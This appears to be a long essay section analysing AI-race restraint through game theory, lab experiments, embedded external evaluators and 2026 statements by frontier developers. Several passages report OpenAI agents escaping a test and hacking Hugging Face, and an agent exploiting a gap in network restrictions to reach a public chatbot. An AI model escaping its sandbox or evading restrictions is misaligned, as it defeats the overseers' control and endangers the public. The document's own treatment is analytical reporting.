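### What the model leaves out

The firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits, so they hold back only when the danger is great. Suppose racing together instead of pacing adds 0.5 a year to the growth rate of both firms' profits. Pacing is then an equilibrium only if the effective hazard is at least 0.5 a year, which means about a 39% chance of disaster within a year. The typical researcher in the survey that Grace cited put the chance that AI ever destroys humanity at only 5–10%. Disaster in this model could be less than extinction, such as an accident that leads governments to shut the industry down. Fudenberg and Koh also note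 that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared at all about the harm to everyone else.

In the model, both firms also know how high the threshold is and how quickly danger grows above it, whereas real developers have no agreed measure of either. Safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do, so the model does not cover a company that moves researchers from capabilities to safety. With only two firms, it is also obvious who broke the agreement and whom to punish.

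The grim trigger is so harsh that after a breach both firms would do better to forgive and start pacing again, but a firm that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. In the model, each firm also sees its rival's capability exactly, whereas a real company might mistake a rival's unexpectedly good AI system for a breach and start the race it wanted to avoid.

### How long can a breach stay hidden?

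Outsiders usually see a company's models only after release. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a monitoring lag, L, between when a company develops a model and when it deploys it. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead when the rival starts racing too.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. With a longer lag, cheating is more profitable, and the game is again a prisoner's dilemma, even though both firms would prefer mutual pacing. The limit is about seven months if racing firms' profits grow 2.7-fold in a year, and under two and a half months if the same growth takes four months. So if AI progress speeds up, companies need to detect breaches sooner.

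More patient firms can tolerate a longer lag. Halving the discount rate from 3 to 1.5 raises the limit from 0.61 units to about 1.4. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because racing would be too dangerous for a firm even if its rival never found out. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium, however short the lag.

This version of the game assumes that a hidden model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. Neither assumption holds for frontier developers, which use their unreleased models for research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. A firm racing in secret could therefore gain more than the game allows, by using its hidden model to build the next one, but it would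 also run some of the risk earlier.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside organization follow their internal research. Anthropic and OpenAI both began doing something like this in late 2026, though mainly to assess safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents such "embedded evaluators" as the first step in a plan to slow AI development. If the evaluators could confirm to rivals that a company was keeping a promise to slow down, the promise would no longer be cheap talk.

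| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | announced October 15, 2026 | agreements signed November 16, 2026 |
| Evaluators | six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, with others in further roles | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | similar to an employee's | what each assessment needs, such as unreleased models, source code and training data |
| Publication | no company veto, but some compulsory redactions | the company may request redactions of confidential information |

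The details about Anthropic come from its own *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The details about OpenAI come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the company's terms.

Both arrangements give evaluators access that rivals have never had. The older practice gave companies more control over what the public learned. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and private information about the pace of progress, then decided which of that information METR could disclose.

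Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI are an example of how an evaluator can be informative even when it can't publish everything. Six people will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from a conversation with an employee, it must establish the fact independently or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal.

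These assessments mostly concern whether models are misbehaving and whether safeguards work, but a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise needs to know how fast the company is moving. Compute and training information are among the best signs of speed, yet Anthropic cites them as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish. The first phase of METR's study of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so METR might find no problems in that run while another project advanced quickly.

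METR has nevertheless shown that an evaluator can publish useful information about speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was accelerating its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. By November, most of the METR staff working on a further assessment had concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

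Brinsa objects that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. The verdict alone might be enough for a rival playing grim trigger, which needs to know only whether the other company has broken the agreed pace. But Anthropic had not agreed to a pace, so METR's finding of an acceleration couldn't count as a breach. The public correction also came about three months after the original statement, which would be soon enough in the example with a seven-month limit but too late in the one with a limit under two and a half months.

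Rivals would also have to trust the evaluator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

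METR's lack of authority is a serious weakness if its job is to stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. It matters less for reassuring rivals, who can respond to a breach themselves and would take it as a warning if Anthropic sent the evaluators away. The social ties may matter more, because a rival that suspects METR of leniency will discount a favorable report.

Access may also shrink once the publicity has passed. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

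METR has agreements with both companies and could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping to a common speed limit, without revealing how either builds its models. The companies would first have to agree on a limit and on how to measure it. Without a limit, better information could even backfire. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that learn they are close in skill cut more corners.

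### Do people hold back when they can see their rival?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a race with no monitoring lag. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race, and chose "safe" or "unsafe" development in every round. After each round, both players saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk.

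A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Each round, the players each earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 units if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If the players were level, they split the prize.

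Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which erased everything the player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's choices that had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Each round on its own is a deadlock, but over the whole race the type of game depends on the maximum risk. The table compares a player who always plays safe with one who always plays unsafe, using expected earnings from the paper's formulas.

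| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | deadlock | 64.0% |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | stag hunt, threshold 68% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | stag hunt, threshold 3% | 56.4% |

When the risk rises from 60% to 90%, the confidence a player needs to choose "always safe" falls from 68% to 3%, yet people behaved almost identically at both levels. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would choose safe development more often at the higher risk. They later added a group with a 10% risk, which chose unsafe development significantly more often. Participants' appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict how they played.

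Players could also use more flexible plans than the table allows. Someone who makes one unsafe choice and is safe afterwards beats an always-safe rival by half a step, with little risk of a setback. When Fernández Domingos and Han add plans that copy the rival's last move, always being safe is never an equilibrium. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. In their evolutionary model of these plans, unsafe choices nearly vanish at that level of risk, but people still made them more than half the time.

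In the main analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's behaviour. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high after the rival had done so. Players tended to match what they saw their rival do, whether it was safe or unsafe. Part of this link may only reflect differences between pairs of players, because it was weaker and fell just short of conventional statistical significance in an analysis that accounted for those differences.

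The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so confirming the patterns would take a new experiment.

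The experiment shows that people can see everything a rival does and still fail to settle on restraint. It is weaker evidence about what companies would do after making a pledge, because the players were anonymous, could not send messages, and faced each other in only one short race. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the players lacked the shared interest in avoiding a catastrophe that Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on.

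### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the two-player race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They collected 60 records of play from each model and compared the first five rounds.

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
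| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but the rival's last move was a poor predictor of the model's next move, whereas for people it was the best predictor. When the researchers sorted all the records into eleven common patterns of play, people showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

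These choices may not reflect an understanding of the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. In the models they tested with different instructions, describing the company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results are therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave, though they suggest that a company using an AI model for advice on such a race might get very different advice depending on the model and the instructions.

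In trial races, adding players had no consistent effect on how often the models made unsafe choices. GPT-5-nano made them 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so even these small differences may have had other causes.

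## What if developers disagree about the danger, or one of many refuses?

Competing companies may not be in the same game. A company that thinks AI is fairly safe may gain by racing no matter what its rivals do, while one that thinks AI is dangerous may want to hold back if the others will. The cautious company has to guess which kind of rival it faces, and even a small doubt that the rival will hold back can make it race. Restraint is harder still when nobody knows how capable AI must be before it becomes dangerous, or when many companies must hold back instead of two.

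### Two companies with different fears

In the LessWrong model, suppose again that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. Racing is then the dominant strategy for any company that estimates the chance of catastrophe at below 10%. Suppose company A estimates it at 2% and company B at 20%. Each company's payoffs are based on its own estimate, and A's payoff is listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
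|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1.16, −1.00 |
| **A races** | 0.80, −2.60 | −0.18, −1.80 |

A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but B expects A to race, in which case B loses 1.80 by racing and 2.60 by holding back. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both companies prefer mutual restraint. Even a sincere promise of restraint from B wouldn't change A's choice. But if A came to share B's estimate of the danger, the game would be a stag hunt in which each company needed to be at least 44% confident that the other would hold back.

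B may not know how great A thinks the danger is. If B believes A is more than 56% likely to put it at 2%, B should race, even if A is as worried as B. Two companies that both put the danger at 20% can therefore race because each believes the other probably puts it at 2%.

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all called for slower development within about a day of each other. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin calls their position a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because no company wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. But a company that would slow down if it had that assurance is in a stag hunt.

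### How a small doubt spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that a little doubt can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. In their model, two countries each decide whether to build new weapons. Building lowers a country's payoff by c, which can reflect money, politics and the leader's scruples, and each country knows only its own c. A country that builds alone gains μ, and a country that doesn't build when its rival does loses d. The payoffs are therefore T = μ − c, R = 0, P = −c and S = −d.

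Because d is larger than any possible cost, a country that expects its rival to build always does better by building too. A country whose cost is above μ is in a stag hunt, while one whose cost is below μ builds regardless of what its rival does.

Suppose that μ is 1, d is 100, and a country's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50. Only 2% of possible rivals would build regardless. But if a country with a cost of 2 holds back, it has a 2% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 2. If it builds, its expected loss is only about 1. It therefore builds too, although it would have held back if it had been sure its rival would.

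By the paper's formula, every country with a cost below about 3 builds for this reason, which raises the share of builders from 2% to 6%. A 6% chance of meeting a builder makes 14% build, and the share then rises to 29%, 60% and 100%. An arms race is certain, although in 96% of pairs both countries would have preferred that neither build. This happens even if no country sees another build, because each can work through the steps in advance.

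The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a householder meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to.

The doubt reaches everyone only if there are enough countries at each step to pass it on. Baliga and Sjöström require that, for every cost c, d times the share of countries with costs below c is at least c. Evenly spread costs meet this condition. If low costs are rare enough, the doubt stops spreading and some countries hold back.

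Contagion also can't occur if one country's cost is public. In the example, if everyone knew that B's cost was above about 3, B could safely hold back, as could 98% of its possible rivals. So one company that could prove how worried it was might help both sides, even if it learned nothing about its rival.

### How talk can stop it

Suppose both countries can send a message before choosing whether to arm. Every country wants its rival to hold back, so an aggressive country would make the same promises as a peaceful one. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is still certain if countries whose cost of arming is below some level send a hostile message and the rest send a conciliatory one.

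They find a less obvious arrangement that works. The countries with the lowest costs send a conciliatory message, and so do those with high costs. Countries with fairly low costs send a hostile one. What happens next depends on the pair of messages:

- If both are hostile, both countries hold back, because the messages show that neither would build against a peaceful rival.
- If one is hostile and the other conciliatory, both build.
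- If both are conciliatory, high-cost countries hold back and the lowest-cost countries build.

A fairly low-cost country accepts more arms races in return for knowing exactly what its rival will do, but a high-cost country would rather risk betrayal than face so many arms races. It can take that risk because a conciliatory message from its rival means the rival isn't one of the fairly low-cost countries, which had spread the doubt to others.

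These messages carry information despite Aumann's objection, because countries differ in how much they care about matching their rival.

In the example, the paper's equations put 8% of countries in the lowest-cost group, 18% in the hostile group and 74% in the high-cost group. The chance that both countries hold back is zero without talk and 58% with it. In 12% of pairs, one country builds alone after both send conciliatory messages.

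The paper's main theorem is that the chance of an arms race falls almost to zero as countries that would build regardless become very rare. If μ is 0.1, so that one country in 500 would build regardless, both countries hold back 84% of the time. If only one in 5,000 would, both hold back about 95% of the time. Even then, the countries must settle on this arrangement. They could instead ignore all messages, or settle on a similar arrangement that avoids an arms race only about half the time.

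Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each tactic. Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, which they treat as sincere, and Germany rejected it. In 1935, Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to keep the agreement. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later held successful arms control talks with it.

### Do AI companies fit this model?

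AI companies probably fit the conditions under which doubt spreads better than the conditions under which it is resolved. Doubt is resolved only if companies that would race regardless are very rare. In the LessWrong model, companies race regardless if they put the danger below 10%, and the typical researcher in the survey Grace cited put it at 5–10%.

Baliga and Sjöström's reasoning implies that doubt about rivals can lead every developer in that model to race. Suppose a rival's estimate of the danger is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30%. A third of possible rivals would then race regardless. Fear of them raises the share racing to 48%, and fear of that larger group raises it further, to 58%, 70%, 90% and finally 100%. If estimates instead run from 0 to 40%, the share can stop rising at 38%. More concern about AI can therefore help even if some companies remain unconcerned,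 because it gives the worried ones less reason to fear each other.

The model also assumes that the two countries' costs are independent of each other. AI companies see the same research and accidents, so their estimates of the danger probably rise and fall together. Martin thinks one reason for the alarm in September was that OpenAI had lost control of a group of AI agents, which hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such an event could make a company more worried about AI but less worried about its rivals. But Baliga and Sjöström expect their result to hold despite shared influences if the players still differ enough from one another.

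Each country in the model also acts as a single person with settled preferences, but a company's investors and employees may disagree with its leader. According to Martin, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. A company might therefore not act on its chief executive's worries about the danger.

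It is also unclear how companies would come to treat an exchange of hostile messages as a sign that both will hold back. If two companies announced they were racing, each would more likely believe the other.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Developers may agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic without knowing how advanced it would have to be. Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy, where countries fear crossing a threshold beyond which warming does sudden and severe damage. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds that treaties can easily coordinate countries if the countries know where the threshold is and avoiding catastrophe is worth much more than it costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference, but coordination normally collapses when countries are uncertain where the threshold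 lies.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this with 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip earned each member €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips themselves, knowing that the pledges were not binding.

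In one version, the group needed 150 chips, or 15 from each player. A player who expected the others to buy their share had good reason to do the same, because the last chip cost €1 and prevented a loss of €15. It was also an equilibrium for everyone to buy nothing, so this was a stag hunt with ten players.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each additional chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also received the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip cost €1. The group still did best by buying 200 chips, but each player did better by leaving the expensive ones to others, so the uncertainty turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

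Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided catastrophe, including all ten for which the size of the loss was uncertain. In each of the two that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 bought so few chips that catastrophe was certain. The other four faced at least an 80% chance of catastrophe, and all four suffered it.

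How much uncertainty can a group tolerate? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculate a dividing line by comparing the loss from catastrophe with the net cost of an expensive chip:

**widest tolerable range = €15 / (€1 − €0.05) = 15.8 chips**

They then compared five versions of the game, with ten groups in each.

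| Threshold | Predicted game | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | stag hunt | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | stag hunt | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 18% |

The top and bottom rows match results from the 2012 paper and appear to come from the same groups, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence. In the second row, the six groups that weren't certain to be safe each had at least a 30% chance of being safe.

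The last column is some of the best evidence that the type of game affects whether people keep unenforced promises. Promises were non-binding in every version, and the average threshold was always 150 chips. Nearly all players kept their word when the payoffs gave them a reason to, but few did when the payoffs strongly favored breaking it.

### Would a warning help?

If uncertainty about the threshold causes the failure, better information should help. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of the money they had left.

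When groups knew that the threshold was $120, nine out of ten reached it. When the threshold could be anywhere between $0 and $240, three out of ten groups reached $120. Halfway through, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. A warning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 made little difference, and four out of ten groups reached $120. When the warning narrowed the range to between $108 and $132, seven out of ten did.

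With so few groups, even the rise from three to seven was not statistically significant. Only two of the groups that received the narrower warning gave the $132 needed to guarantee their safety.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because catastrophe in these experiments depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, whereas one AI company could cross a dangerous threshold alone. But an unknown threshold weakens restraint in that case too. Suppose each step forward in capability gains the company 0.5, and a catastrophe would lose it 9. If the company knows that the next step is the dangerous one, it stops. If the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next 30 steps, the next step has an expected loss of 9 / 30 = 0.3, which is less than the gain, so the company takes it. It will take up to 12 steps before stopping, which carries a 40% chance of catastrophe in total.

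The players in these experiments at least knew the range and the odds, which AI developers don't. A company may also doubt that its rivals would accept any warning. Tests of AI systems could help if they showed that a specific capability was dangerous and close. A general finding that AI might become uncontrollable within some years would be more like the wider warning, which had little effect.

### Six companies instead of two

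Suppose six companies are level at the frontier, and restraint fails if any of them races. A company that is 90% confident that each of its five rivals will hold back, and treats their choices as independent, can be only 59% confident that all five will (0.9⁵). If it is 80% confident in each, the figure is 33%. A company that puts the danger at 20% needs to be 44% confident that all five will hold back, so it should hold back in the first case and race in the second. In Aumann's stag hunt, where the threshold is 87.5%, the company would need to be about 97% confident in each rival.

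These figures are too pessimistic if the rivals' choices are correlated. If all five would respond to the same evidence, or follow whichever company slowed first, confidence that all of them will slow could be nearly as high as confidence that one will.

Economists study this problem with weakest-link games, in which the result depends on the least cooperative player. *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), describes the classic one, from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). Each player chose a number from 1 to 7, and earnings depended on that number and on the smallest number anyone chose. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

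Groups of 14 to 16 people quickly fell to the worst equilibrium, in which everyone chose 1. Some groups reached the best equilibrium when choosing too high a number cost nothing, but they fell again when the cost returned. Pairs who kept the same partner reached the best equilibrium.

Group size helps explain the difference, because a player in a larger group needs more confidence in each of the others. If the only choices were 7 and 1, then 7 would be better for a player who was more than 50% confident that nobody else would choose 1. With one partner, that requires 50% confidence in the partner. With 14 others, it requires about 95% confidence in each. Six frontier developers fall between these cases, and like the fixed pairs, they face the same rivals year after year.

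Talk can help larger groups too. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, had groups of nine play the same game for eight rounds. In some sessions, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 before each round to indicate their planned choice, and everyone saw how many players had sent each number. These messages helped groups coordinate on the best equilibrium, even though the players didn't always send the same number.

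However, a player who chooses 1 in this game earns $0.70 whatever the others do, so, unlike an AI company that plans to race, that player gains nothing by misleading the others.

*Communication in Games*, a more recent survey by Agranov, finds that talk has on average worked better in pairs than in larger groups. She cautions that this comparison is between different experiments, and she knows of none that directly tested how group size changes the effect of talk. She also finds that talk does little when only one player would gain from reaching the better equilibrium.

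Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because experimenters have found so many ways to prevent it. In a 2005 experiment, Weber started with a small group that coordinated well and added members slowly, making sure that each newcomer knew the group's record. This suggests that an agreement among AI companies might work better if it began with two of them and added others later than if it tried to include all six at once.

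### Which hold-outs can spoil restraint?

Not every company has to take part. Experimenters have also run games in which earnings depend on the group's median choice, so one person who refuses to cooperate can't ruin the result for everyone. Devetag and Ortmann report that groups of nine in such a game tended to stay near the level at which they began, instead of falling to the lowest one. The payoffs also differed from those of the weakest-link game in other ways, so the median rule may not be the only reason the groups didn't fall.

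How much one company's refusal to slow down matters depends mainly on how far behind that company is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most capable firm. If one of six equally capable companies refuses, it keeps advancing the frontier, and the other five fall behind without making the world much safer. They then have little reason to keep their own promises. If a company is well behind, its refusal creates no new danger until it approaches the capabilities the leaders have already reached, so the leaders can slow down without it until then.

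The most likely holdouts include Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These groups overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. As of late 2026, those models are some months behind the leading American ones.

If the followers kept going at full speed, leaders who were six months ahead could stop for about six months, or work at half speed for about a year, before the followers caught up. The lead would last longer if the followers depend on copying the leaders' methods, because the slowdown would leave them less to copy.

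In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reads Amodei's plan as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

A leading group could probably manage a more modest slowdown alone. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, but delays of that size could fit within a six-month lead, while a delay of several years could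 not.

Promises will probably also work less well with companies that are behind. A follower gains ground when the leaders pause, so it may not want the agreement that the leaders want. Talk helped little in the experiments where only one side stood to gain. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports another experiment on avoiding a shared catastrophe. Talk improved the results there by encouraging people who were already willing to contribute, but it didn't change how the free riders behaved.

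Even if a company promises not to release its next open-weight model, it can't take back one that people have already downloaded, or promise how they will use it. If a downloaded model were capable enough to be dangerous, restraint would depend on everyone with the hardware to run it, and no agreement among six companies could cover them all.

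## What do developers' words and actions show about the game they are in?

In 2026, the leaders of most frontier developers said that AI should advance more slowly, while their companies kept releasing more capable models. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, but so would companies in a stag hunt if they didn't trust each other. The two games differ in what a company does when it expects its rivals to hold back, and there was little chance to observe this in 2026.

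### Who asked for a slowdown

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 people. They warn that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can learn to understand or control it. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

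The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask for the ability to slow down, which someone could want without thinking anybody should slow down yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,095 signers among about 26,000 employees of the leading labs (4%), but the share was much higher among the best-known researchers.

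The companies were divided. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed and argued that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, but he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

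On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test that summer and hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to study how today's models go wrong.

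Amodei's plan has three steps. The first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, is the only one he committed Anthropic to taking without waiting for its rivals. The second includes limits on the speed of progress and requires companies in democratic countries to act together, with government help where the law prevents this. The third is an agreement with authoritarian governments. Until that agreement exists, Amodei wrote, companies in democracies can't safely slow down by more than their lead over China.

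His rivals replied within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of the three named a speed, a starting date or a condition in his reply.

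In his second essay, published by November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he still thought developers should slow down. He proposed a law with five elements, including a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Soon afterwards, OpenAI proposed agreed limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Developers would show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI doesn't say in the proposal where the first limit should be.

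### Would a company in a prisoner's dilemma say the same?

In both games, a company prefers everyone holding back (R) to everyone racing (P), so it can sincerely ask for a rule that binds all companies, whether or not it would keep a promise that nobody enforced. It also usually gains if its rivals slow down while it races, so it has a reason to sound cooperative even if it isn't. If the leaders' statements are sincere, they are evidence against a deadlock, in which companies prefer everyone racing, but they don't show whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

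Elon Musk's record shows that calls for a pause can reveal little about what a company will do next. In March 2023, he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he founded xAI the same month.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but that a lab that slows down alone risks losing. That description fits a stag hunt equally well, because it doesn't compare racing alone (T) with mutual restraint (R).

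Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no lab can "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", because none has solved alignment and monitoring well enough. If so, a lab that kept racing after every rival stopped would still be in danger from its own models, which lowers T. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That is above the turning point in the LessWrong model's main example, but his figure covers AI from every company, while the model uses the chance that the winner loses control. Neither man alone decides how fast his company goes.

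Amodei does have that power at Anthropic, and his views offer some evidence for each game. He fears enormous damage soon, but he also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. A leader that confident in his own company's care might race even if rivals had slowed down.

Amodei rejects the idea that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He describes its strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and the market pushes other companies to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which leads others to race too. He considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low to justify the racing.

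Actions could be more informative than these statements. Suppose a rival thinks OpenAI is equally likely to prefer mutual restraint or racing alone, and that it would be three times as likely to accept a burdensome limit if it preferred mutual restraint than if it preferred racing alone. If OpenAI accepts the limit, then by Bayes' rule the rival should be 75% confident that OpenAI prefers mutual restraint. The rival still wouldn't know what OpenAI will do, since a company that prefers mutual restraint may race if it expects others to.

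### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The pause lasted two weeks. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

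The second pause followed an accident on September 20. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent was supposed to train on a stored copy of the web but found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It resumed on October 1, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

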